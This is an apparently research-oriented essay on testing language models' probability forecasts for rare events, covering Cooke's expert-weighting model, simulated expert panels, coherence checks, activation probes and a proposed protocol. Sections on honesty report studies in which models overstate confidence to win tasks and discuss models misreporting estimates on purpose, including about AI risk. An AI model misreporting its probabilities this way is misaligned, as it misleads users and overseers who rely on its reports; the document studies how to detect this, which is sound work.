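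But however many valves the tester observes, the result is only one draw from the forecaster's credal distribution. A low failure rate would be unsurprising whether the forecaster had given the high rate a credence of 10% or 1%. To check the credences, the tester needs many designs, each with its own unknown rate.

### What can work for a one-off catastrophe

None of these methods can grade the spread of a forecast for an event that does not repeat. For human extinction caused by AI, there is no second outcome with the same probability and no rate to measure later, and no one would be left to score the forecast if it happened.

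Dams are an easier case because many share a design, but even then pairs of dams can be used to measure only the uncertainty they have in common. Suppose each dam has its own independent 10% chance of a hidden flaw. The probability that two dams both fail is then the square of the mean failure probability, so the pair method gives a variance of zero, even though the forecaster is as unsure about each dam as before. A second outcome for the same dam would solve this, but a dam that has collapsed can't fail again the next year.

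A tester can do more with the hypotheses behind the spread. Engineers can survey a dam's foundations to find out whether it has the flaw, so a credence that it does can be scored like any other yes-or-no forecast. If a tenth of the dams have the flaw, independently of one another, and the surveys are reliable, about 19 surveys would typically favour a 10% credence over a 1% credence by a factor of 15. That difference in credence changes the mean ninefold, and it can be tested without waiting for a dam to fail.

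The surveys don't test the other two numbers in the running example, the chances of failure with and without the flaw. The 1 in 1,000 for flawed dams affects the mean far more than the other does, and a tester could check it only against the record of many dams already known to have the flaw. A new technology may have no such record, and possibly no survey could show which hypothesis is true.

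## What can tests of human experts in risk analysis show about models?

Risk analysts often have to ask experts about quantities that nobody can measure yet, such as the chance of a reactor accident. Because they can't check those answers, they also ask seed questions, to which they know the answers and the experts don't. If the ranges an expert gives for the seed questions usually contain the true values, that expert deserves more trust on the other questions. A tester can question a language model the same way, and several groups have begun to compare simulated experts with human ones.

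### Cooke's classical model

The best-known test of this kind is the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke and detailed in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022). For each seed question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bands, to which the expert has in effect assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. With 20 seed questions, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers should fall in these bands.

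Suppose the actual counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so that eight true answers lie outside the expert's 90% ranges instead of two. Cooke measures the mismatch with the statistic

$$2N\sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where *N* is the number of seeds, *s* is the share of true answers in a band and *p* is the expert's probability for that band. In this case it is

$$40\left[2 \times 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.05} + 2 \times 0.3\,\ln\frac{0.3}{0.45}\right] \approx 12.4$$

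If the expert's probabilities were right and the questions were independent, this statistic would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. It would be at least this large about 6 times in 1,000. That p-value, 0.006, is the expert's calibration score, and the best possible score is 1.

| True answers in the four bands | Inside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
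| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 60% | 0.006 |
| 1, 3, 15, 1 | 90% | 0.03 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 100% | 0.24 |

If 15 true values fall between an expert's median and 95th percentile, the expert's ranges are the right width but the medians are consistently too low, and the expert scores poorly. An expert whose ranges are wide enough to always contain the true value is penalized much less.

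Most studies use about ten seeds, which is enough to detect only large differences between experts. With ten seeds instead of twenty, in the same proportions (2, 3, 3 and 2), the overconfident expert's score rises from 0.006 to 0.10. Cooke accepts this limitation because experts on the same panel usually differ widely.

Language models can answer thousands of seeds, which makes their scores hard to compare with people's, because even slight miscalibration gives a score near zero when there are enough seeds. Ranges that contain the truth 80% of the time score 0.62 on 20 seeds but only 0.03 on 100. Cooke solves this by using the smaller number of seeds for both sides. To compare a model with people who answered ten seeds, a tester would calculate the model's shares from all its answers but set *N* to 10 in the formula.

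The information score measures how narrow the ranges are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, then extends it slightly at both ends. The score compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over that interval. If *r* is the fraction of the interval that a band covers, the score for one question is

$$\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

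For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, Cooke recommends spreading the comparison distribution evenly on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the interval for a failure rate runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100. An expert with percentiles of 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 scores 0.70. Another expert with the same median but a range half as wide on that scale scores 1.31.

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the average information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off, often 0.05 or 0.01. The analyst averages the experts' distributions using these weights. If the narrow expert has a calibration score of 0.006 and an average information score of 1.31, and the wide expert has scores of 0.62 and 0.70, the wide expert would get about 98% of the weight without a cut-off. Calibration scores commonly differ by several orders of magnitude within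 a panel, while information scores usually differ by less than a factor of three, so narrow ranges rarely make up for bad calibration.

This order of priorities differs from that of an ordinary scoring rule. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, object to adding up Brier scores because someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss gets the same total whether 50 or 100 of 100 tosses land heads. The objection is fair when a forecaster is judged by that total alone, but the Brier score can still rank two forecasters. If all 100 tosses landed heads, another forecaster who had said 90% each time would have scored far better.

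### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether Cooke's performance weights do better than the simpler method of weighting every expert equally. Colson and Cooke compared the two methods in 33 studies, scoring each method by its calibration multiplied by its information. Performance weights scored higher in 32 of the studies, but the test was lenient because it used the same seeds that had set the weights.

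They then used some of the seeds to set the weights and the rest to test them. With 80% of the seeds used for setting the weights, performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good. But this advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. The performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones, but their calibration scores were about three quarters as high. On this evidence, someone who mainly wants ranges that contain the truth could reasonably prefer equal weights.

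Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method performs on new questions and whether its weights encourage honest answers. According to Colson and Cooke, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Two later analyses by other researchers used more studies and reached opposite conclusions.

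Colson and Cooke argue that tests that remove one seed at a time are biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and half of the recorded tosses are heads. The experts have done equally well, so the combined forecast is 50%. Removing a single tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the combined forecast gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. This bias would matter less with more seeds and less extreme experts. Scores from small samples are still unstable. Cooke (2008) reported that removing one of ten seeds often changes the calibration score of the weighted combination by a factor of two or three.

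Critics have also argued that nobody has a valid measure of expertise for weighting experts unequally. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply to one such critique, points out that the critique's evaluation did not use the large public record of experts' performance. That record shows lasting differences between experts. In 58 studies, Cooke repeatedly shuffled the answers among the experts on each panel, which would change little if they were equally good. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance would explain, although experts may have been interchangeable in a fifth to a quarter of the studies.

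Weighting the experts on a panel can't correct the combined estimate when all of them are wrong. In one of the 58 studies, the weighted combination had a calibration score of only 0.00004. The models on a panel of language models could also all be wrong together, because they share much of their training text.

Colson and Cooke report that averaging experts' percentiles, instead of their distributions, produced ranges that were much too narrow. In 18 of the 33 studies, the averaged percentiles were so badly calibrated that a standard test would reject them at the 5% level. The same problem can arise when someone combines several runs of a model. Suppose one run gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 for the dam's chance of failing, and another gives 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Averaging these percentiles on a logarithmic scale gives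 a 90% range from about 1 in 320,000 to 1 in 3,200, which excludes both runs' medians. Averaging the distributions gives a range that includes both.

### Panels of simulated experts

Many risk studies collect judgments with the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and give reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. A study usually takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the people with language models playing five different experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer.

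One of their tests resembles a set of seed questions. From three benchmarks (sets of standard tasks) that measure how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity work, they hid one success rate at a time and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the remaining results and descriptions of the agents. For the two most capable models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results would have given errors of 12 to 20 points.

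The ranges were much less reliable. They contained the true rate between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated confidence intervals. On Cooke's test with 20 seeds, a model that offered them as 90% ranges would score 0.62 if 16 of them contained the true answer and about 1 in a million if eight did, assuming the errors were balanced on both sides.

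Even the correlations partly reflect distinctions that are easy to make. On one benchmark, agents attempted three kinds of task, some much harder than others. The correlation was above 0.9 across all the results but averaged 0.71 within a single kind of task.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), cybersecurity specialists estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with help from an AI of a given ability. Only seven specialists answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people who had misread the question. The two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5.0 points, but when people disagree this much, matching one panel is weak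 evidence of accuracy.

Lorenz and Fritz also used models to repeat a study that had asked 22 specialists, under Cooke's protocol, how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For strong warming by 2050, the models' median estimates were about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. Lorenz and Fritz weighted all the experts equally in this comparison, so it did not test performance weights.

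The wording of a question caused human and simulated experts to disagree about ransom payments. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz wanted the amount paid by those who pay, but most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two figures. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. A model asked about the dam could make the same kind of mistake by giving the chance of failure during an extreme flood when the user wanted the chance of failure this year. Reading the model's reasons would reveal the mistake, while another statistical test of the answers might not.

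The spread of answers across a panel was a poor guide to uncertainty. In the third repeated study, answers from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, and discussion cut this to 0.5. Answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 after. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend looking at the first round and at disagreement between models.

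### Close on the probabilities, far apart in the tails

The ransom question comes from a study by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine human experts about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, then put the same questions to five personas run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

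The differences grew when Murray and colleagues combined the estimates into a total risk. The human experts' predicted increases in risk from AI were sometimes more than ten times as large as the models'. The experts' distribution was also so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of their estimates. As the AI in the scenario became more capable, the experts' distributions developed heavier tails, but the models' did not. Comparing only the probabilities for each step would have missed most of these differences.

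Measured across all the questions, the simulated experts also used uncertainty less consistently than the human experts. Murray and colleagues measured this in people by checking whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimate was further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts and averaged 0.38. The simulated experts' lower consistency suggests that the width of a model's range may carry little information about how uncertain its estimate is. It doesn't prove that their ranges were wrong, because an expert who disagrees with the group can be right to be confident.

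The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task. The prompt had said that this AI could also solve every easier task, so the risk should not have been lower. The models may have been judging how relevant each task was to the attack, or the researchers may have ranked the tasks incorrectly. People made similar mistakes less often, perhaps because they saw all the tasks together. Testers can check for such inconsistencies without knowing any true answers. For example, a model should never give a dam a lower chance of failing in the next ten years than in the next year.

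Narrow ranges also lowered some risk estimates. In two of nine attack scenarios, the estimated total risk was lower when attackers had the best current AI than when they had none. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could slow skilled attackers down, but they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those supplied for attacks without AI. Narrowing a range that is skewed toward high values lowers its mean, as in the earlier lognormal example, so a model could underestimate a dam's risk even if its median were right.

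After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that simulated experts are promising, partly because few people understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity. But they list calibration against known answers as an unsolved problem, and note that human experts disagree, which makes it unclear what to compare the simulated experts with. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, so the models can't be checked against past events the way a flood model can be checked against flood records.

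The workshop report also warns of "epistemic circularity", where AI systems estimate the risks of systems like themselves. A model that recognised such a question might misreport on purpose. Circularity is less of a concern for questions about a dam, although gaps in the training data could still bias the estimate. For both kinds of question, agreement with human experts can't replace a test against measured answers. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk estimate when the whole can't be tested, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers.

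### From ordinary seeds to rare events

Doing well on ordinary seed questions is weak evidence that a model can judge rare events, because an average error of five percentage points is far larger than the probability of a rare event. A model could report 1% for every rate below 1% and score almost as well on the measures that Lorenz and Fritz used.

In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) analysed 6,761 expert forecasts and found that performance varied more between questions than between people. If the same holds for models, a good score on seed questions about market shares or river flows may not predict performance on failure rates. The seeds should therefore match the real question in subject and order of magnitude.

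Even well-matched seeds need a different analysis, because Cooke deliberately chose measures that depend little on the tails. Suppose a model gives the failure rates of 100 components the same 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. Five components have rates above the 95th percentile, as they should. The calibration score is the same whether those five fail at a rate of 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 100. But the average failure rate across all 100 components would be about 3 in a million in the first case and about 500 in a million in the second.

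A tester who cares about the mean should therefore ask for it separately and compare the total of the stated means with the total of the measured rates. In this example, a lognormal fitted to the percentiles has a mean of about 2.7 in a million, which is nearly right in one case and almost 200 times too low in the other. The comparison of totals depends on a few components with high rates, so it needs many seeds.

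Cooke's bands also work only when belief is spread smoothly. In the running example, the 5th and 50th percentiles are both 1 in a million. If measured rates for sound dams scattered slightly around that value, about 45% of the true answers would fall below the 5th percentile, and a forecaster with excellent credences would fail the test. For beliefs like this, the tester should ask instead for a credence in each order of magnitude and count how often the true rate falls in each one.

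### Seeds with small measurable rates

A seed for rare events can be any small rate that the tester has measured precisely. Insurers know how often certain claims arise, and manufacturers know how often common parts fail. If a record contains 100 events, the statistical error in the rate is about 10%, far smaller than a forecaster's range of several orders of magnitude. Recording 100 failures of a part with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per year takes about a million component-years of service.

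Each seed tests a whole range, so a test needs far fewer questions. In an earlier example, checking a model's point forecasts near 1 in 1,000 against single outcomes took roughly 16,000 questions, but 20 parts with well-measured failure rates are enough to detect a model whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The test still depends on millions of trials, which other people have already recorded in measuring those failure rates.

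Rare outputs of language models could provide more seeds. For example, a tester could ask a small open model a million times to pick a number from 1 to 1,000 and count how often it picks 517. The tester would then give the forecasting model the exact prompt and settings and ask it to predict that rate. The table shows how well a million independent replies would measure rates of different sizes.

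| True rate | Expected occurrences | Likely error in the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | About 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | About 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Up to about a factor of 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | Too large to be useful |

Direct counting is therefore practical down to about 1 in 10,000, and tests at 1 in a million would need other methods. For a single token after a fixed prompt, a tester with access to the model can read the probability directly. For broader behaviour, such as giving dangerous advice in reply to an ordinary question, researchers can use statistical methods that estimate rates too small to count, including those compared in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The answer to the seed question is then itself an estimate, so the tester should first check the method on rates large enough to count.

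None of the trials described here has used such rates as seeds. A first trial could use 200 seeds, half from service records and half from model outputs, with rates from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. The forecasting model would state a mean and several percentiles for each seed, each in a separate conversation so that it could not learn from earlier questions. The tester would score each order of magnitude separately and compare the model with a simple forecaster that gives the same wide range every time. If calibration worsened steadily as the rates fell, that would be a strong reason to distrust the model at 1 in a million. If it didn't, the case for trusting the model would be stronger but still incomplete.

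Seeds from service records are closer in subject to the dam than seeds about other models' outputs, which a model might predict well for reasons unrelated to engineering. If it did well on both kinds, the result would be harder to dismiss. Seeds can also share a source of error. If one recording error affected every rate in a database, the calibration score would count it as many mistakes.

### Memorised answers

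A model may have read the answer to a seed question during training. If it remembers the exact rate, it can give a narrow range around it and score well on both calibration and information. Cooke's method would then give the model a large weight on questions it can't answer from memory. Human experts can remember published figures too, but a language model has read far more of them.

When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlations on two of their benchmarks fell from above 0.9 to below zero. Most of the difference came from the agents' names. A model could use a name to recall a published score or, legitimately, to judge which agent is more capable. The correlations were also high on two benchmarks released after the two main models' training data ended, where recall of the results is unlikely to be the explanation.

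New data give less protection against memorized answers when the questions ask for actuarial rates, which often change little from year to year. A model that knows last year's rate of death by lightning can repeat it and be nearly right for this year. That answer shows real knowledge, but not whether the model can estimate a rate it has never seen. Private maintenance records would make a better test, as would data on unusual subsets, such as claims for one type of pump in one region. Testers should also turn off web search and compare scores on published and unpublished seed questions of similar difficulty.

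Model outputs have an advantage here because a tester can write a new prompt and measure a rate that did not exist before. The tester would have to keep the results private, since later models could learn them if they were published.

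## How can an evaluation tell whether a stated probability is honest?

Seed questions show whether a model's probabilities are accurate, but an inaccurate forecast can still be honest. Suppose a model tells the dam operator that the probability of failure is 1 in a million, although the evidence supports the running example and its mean of 1 in 9,900. Four different failures could produce that answer:

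- **Ignorance.** The model has overlooked the possibility of a hidden flaw.
- **Unclear question.** The model gives the flaw a 10% credence but takes the question as a request for the most likely chance.
- **Inconsistent summarising.** The prompt asks for the mean, and the model states the right credences elsewhere but doesn't average them.
- **Misreporting.** The model acts as though the probability were about 1 in 10,000 but states 1 in a million.

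More evidence would help a model that doesn't know enough, a better prompt would help if the question is unclear, and a calculator would help a model that summarises its evidence poorly. None of these would stop a model from misreporting its estimate, so an evaluation has to distinguish between these four causes of an inaccurate probability.

### What an honest forecast is

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it is true and honest if it is the one the speaker considers most probable. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee repeats it, the call is honest but not truthful.

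They also point out that an uncertain agent can read a question in several ways. Applied to the dam's chance of failing, the readings lead to different honest answers:

| Reading of the question | Honest answer in the running example |
|---|---|
| Is there a value you believe to be the right one? | 1 in a million, if 90% credence is enough for belief |
| What is your credence in each value? | 90% for 1 in a million, 10% for 1 in 1,000 |
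| What is the expected value? | 1 in 9,900 |
| What is your best guess? | 1 in a million |

Friedl and colleagues adopt the best-guess reading because they study plain assertions, such as "the sun is shining". They say the other readings would require a different definition of honesty. Under the best-guess reading, a model that answers 1 in a million is honest, even though the operator needs a number a hundred times higher.

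A definition for forecasts therefore has to include the summary the user asked for. Let *B* be the credal distribution that best explains the model's answers and choices in other conversations, *T* the requested summary, and *r* the model's report. The report is honest if

$$r = T(B)$$

to within the scatter of repeated answers. *B* doesn't have to be accurate, and the definition leaves open whether the model has beliefs in a philosophical sense. An arithmetic slip also breaks the equation, so a tester who finds a mismatch still has to work out its cause.

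### Tests of the probability axioms

A tester can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other without knowing what happened. The simplest check is to ask about a statement and its negation separately, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. Li, He and Li (2026) did this in *Beyond Calibration* for 480 pairs of statements about short texts. The sum was off by 0.064 on average for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, it was off by 0.122 on average when the model wrote its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers used its token probabilities. Going by its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs.

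Some inconsistency is only random variation. Li and colleagues measured this variation by asking Jev every question twice, and found that Jev's misses were about five times as large as it would produce.

For the dam, an error of 0.064 would be more than 600 times the mean. Jev couldn't report that mean anyway. According to earlier work cited by Li and colleagues, it answers in steps of 0.01 and never returned 0 in 2.4 million answers. Its lowest possible answer therefore appears to be 1%, although this doesn't show that ordinary language models have such a minimum.

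Passing one check is weak evidence that a model will pass another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models broke the conjunction rule (two events together can't be more likely than either alone) on 0% to 10% of questions. But they failed about 28% to 33% of the questions testing whether a probability moves the right way as a cause gets stronger.

A more useful check for the dam compares a direct estimate with one calculated from the model's estimates for each possible cause. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the event's probability given each cause, all in separate conversations. By the law of total probability, the last two sets of answers should combine to give the first. The average gap in log-odds was smallest for GPT-6.1 Sol (0.08, or about 1.5 percentage points) and Claude Opus 5.5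 (0.12, or about 1.9 percentage points), and largest for Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.37).

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate lasting inconsistency from random scatter. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26. The lasting inconsistency was 0.28 for Gemini but 0.11 for GLM, which was not clearly different from zero. Gemini's figure can exceed its average gap because lasting inconsistency is measured as a root-mean-square. Averaging several answers should therefore help GLM more than Gemini.

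In all seven models, larger gaps between the direct estimate and the one built from hypotheses went with larger errors, but a gap doesn't show which estimate to trust. When Gemini's two estimates differed widely, the one built from hypotheses was closer to the truth 64% of the time. Where Haiku's estimates differed most, the direct estimate had the smaller average error.

In the dam example, a direct answer of 1 in a million would differ from the decomposed answer of 1 in 9,900 by 4.6 in log-odds, far more than any model's average gap. But Potash used only questions with true probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and treated every answer below 1% as 1%. Under that rule, both answers about the dam would be recorded as 1%, so a tester working with rare events would have to remove it.

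In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) combined many consistency checks into one measure, the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events concerning a stock's next-day return, for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar staked. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase it tenfold, so a tester comparing two prompts should change only one thing at a time.

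This measure would also miss the error about the dam. In the earlier betting example, the gambler made a sure $99.90 on three tickets that could each pay $1 million, or about 0.003 cents per dollar of possible payout. Andrews and Sarkar calculate that rounding answers to four decimal places can by itself produce up to 0.005 cents per dollar. A tester should instead compare the probabilities as ratios, so that a hundredfold error counts as large.

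Coherent answers can still be wrong or insincere. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Likewise, a model that gave the hidden flaw zero probability in every conversation would pass all these tests, whether it had overlooked the flaw or deliberately left it out.

### Do the model's choices match its stated probability?

A model's choices may reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same patient records in two separate conversations. In one, the model stated the probability that the patient had a disease. In the other, it diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or declined to decide. If the stated probability reflected everything the model used, then among patients with the same stated probability, the model's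 choice should not help predict who was ill.

The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations of model setup and task, the model's choice carried some information that its stated probability lacked. Adding the choice to a statistical prediction of the illness reduced the prediction's squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% to 6% for the others. For DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average reduction was not clearly different from zero.

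Random variation could explain part of this result. Suppose a model's reasoning usually leads to 20% for one patient and 40% for another, but in one run it gives 30% for both. In a separate run, the model is still more likely to diagnose the second patient, so its choice adds information to the stated probabilities even though the model concealed nothing. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that about half the variation in two models' repeated answers to the same question depended on the reasoning they had written first. A tester could reduce the effect of this variation by averaging several stated probabilities for each patient before making the comparison.

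Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a single degree of belief could explain a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. The models had to state a probability in some questions and make a decision in others, where the stakes were described as a probability threshold, the costs of two kinds of error, or a bet. The researchers inferred a degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

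For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent and often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

Instructing a model to act only above a set probability can expose misreporting. If the model follows a 10% threshold but reports only a tenth of the probability it acts on, it will seem to start acting at 1%. Smolin and Wilder compared three models in detail, and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds. But their lowest threshold was 5%, so the study can't show whether a model that reports 1 in a million would act as though the probability were 1 in 10,000.

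A mismatch between a model's stated probability and its choice can also come from the choice. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models can often state their uncertainty accurately, yet fail to act on it even when errors carry severe penalties. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites similar conflicts in prediction-market betting and tool use. The model's preferences are another possible cause. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to revert to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. For example, a model might lower the reservoir at a risk of 1 in a million because it treats any dam failure as unacceptable.

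The urn comparisons described earlier largely avoid this problem, because the model's choice of ticket has no effect on whether the dam fails. The model could still avoid betting on a disaster, so the tester should also offer tickets on what a survey of the foundation will find.

Consistency between a model's choices and its reported probabilities is also different from consistency among those probabilities. When Yamin and colleagues ran a version of the direct-versus-decomposed comparison on the same medical tasks, the models that did well on the tests of choices did not necessarily do well on the comparison.

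### Probes of a forecaster's activations

Researchers can also compare a model's stated confidence with a probe's estimate based on the model's activations. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast news events. The model answered open questions and stated how likely each answer was to prove right, while a probe estimated the same probability. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated about 93% confidence, its answers were right only 70% of the time.

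The probe's better calibration doesn't by itself show that the model was hiding anything. The researchers trained the probe on answers labelled right or wrong, so it learned how often answers with similar activations turn out to be wrong. A tester could correct the stated numbers in much the same way, by replacing 93% with 70%. The two measures also separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, scoring 0.756 and 0.758 (guessing would score 0.5), so the probe's better-scaled numbers didn't rank the answers any better.

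In GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, the probe ranked answers better than stated confidence did, scoring 0.783 against 0.691. It kept an advantage after the researchers removed cases in which the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. The activations therefore contained information about likely errors that the stated number lacked. This doesn't show that the model concealed the information, because it may have failed to use it.

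A model can look as if it is concealing what it knows when its score for one answer is just too high. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered yes every time, although half of them didn't. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with a score of 0.964, and the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" separated them nearly as well, at 0.887. Because the score for "yes" was too high throughout, moving the cut-off by a fixed amount raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt worked about as well.

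A tester should therefore recalibrate the stated probabilities and check the token probabilities before treating a probe's advantage as a sign of concealment. The tester would still need to link any remaining gap to the model's behaviour. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) emphasises that being able to read a model's internal state does not mean being able to predict what the model will do.

Probes can also help check the reasons a model gives. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the forecaster's prompts. This changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those, the written reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs, although the probe's estimate usually moved in the same direction as the stated probability. A tester could do the same with the dam's inspection report. If removing it changed the forecast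 tenfold but left the explanation unchanged, the operator shouldn't rely on that explanation.

Dams fail too rarely to provide enough outcomes to train a probe of the model's activations. A tester could instead train the probe on surveyed dams to predict whether each has a flaw. If the probe ranked the dams much better than the model's stated credences did, those credences would be leaving out some of the information in the activations.

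### When a confident answer wins the work

Incentives can distort a report even when the model knows the right probability. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026, *The Confidence Game*) told a language model its true chance of succeeding at each task. The model earned a fee whenever a simulated user gave it the task, and the user's decision depended partly on the model's stated confidence. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and almost never understated its chances.

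In a second experiment, the model estimated its chances of answering mathematics questions correctly. Outside the game, it stated an average confidence of 82% and was right 73% of the time. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. The reports also became less useful to the user for telling right answers from wrong ones. Average confidence was 28.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher in it.

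In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first asked models to restate their confidence with nothing at stake, which gave a baseline for ordinary variation. When higher confidence helped a model win selection, its reported confidence rose 0.218 above that baseline. Adding a Brier score to the payoff reduced the rise to 0.070, but about half of the eligible models still raised their reported confidence past the cut-off for selection.

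A proper score doesn't remove this incentive by itself, because winning brings a fixed reward while a small misstatement costs very little. If winning is worth *b*, the misstatement is *d*, and the Brier score has weight η, misreporting pays whenever

$$b > \eta d^2$$

For rare events, a dishonest report adds almost nothing to the expected penalty. Suppose an operator will keep using a model only if it puts the dam's risk at 1 in 100,000 or lower. If the model's honest estimate is 1 in 9,900, reporting 1 in 100,000 instead adds less than 0.00000001 to its expected Brier penalty and about 0.00014 to its expected logarithmic penalty. Almost any reward for being kept would outweigh either increase.

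Zhou and colleagues subtracted the value of winning from a model's payoff. When the models could see the expected payoff of each possible report, this cut the average distortion from 0.325 to 0.014 or less. But the method requires the tester to know what winning is worth to the model.

Both experiments put the payoff in the prompt, so the models may just have played the role it described. The results show that models can misreport when given an incentive, but not how often they misreport in ordinary use. They also cover only a model's confidence in its own work, where the incentive is to report a high number. A dam operator may prefer a low one, so an evaluation has to test for both overstated and understated probabilities.

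### A combined protocol

The following protocol combines these tests with the earlier elicitation methods and adapts them to rare events. No study described here has run all of it. The tester asks each question about 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

1. Name the summary. Ask for the mean of the model's distribution over the dam's chance of failing this year. Separately, ask the ordinary question, "How likely is the dam to fail this year?"
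2. Ask for the full distribution in a different conversation, with a credence for each order of magnitude.
3. Calculate the mean of that distribution and compare it with the mean the model reported.
4. Repeat the questions in percentages and as "1 in N".
5. Ask for the credence in a hidden flaw and the chance of failure with and without it, then combine the answers into a second estimate.
6. Offer the model a choice between a ticket on the dam and a ticket on an urn, and find the number of balls at which its preference switches.
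7. Include seed questions about small, measured rates and about dams that engineers have already surveyed.
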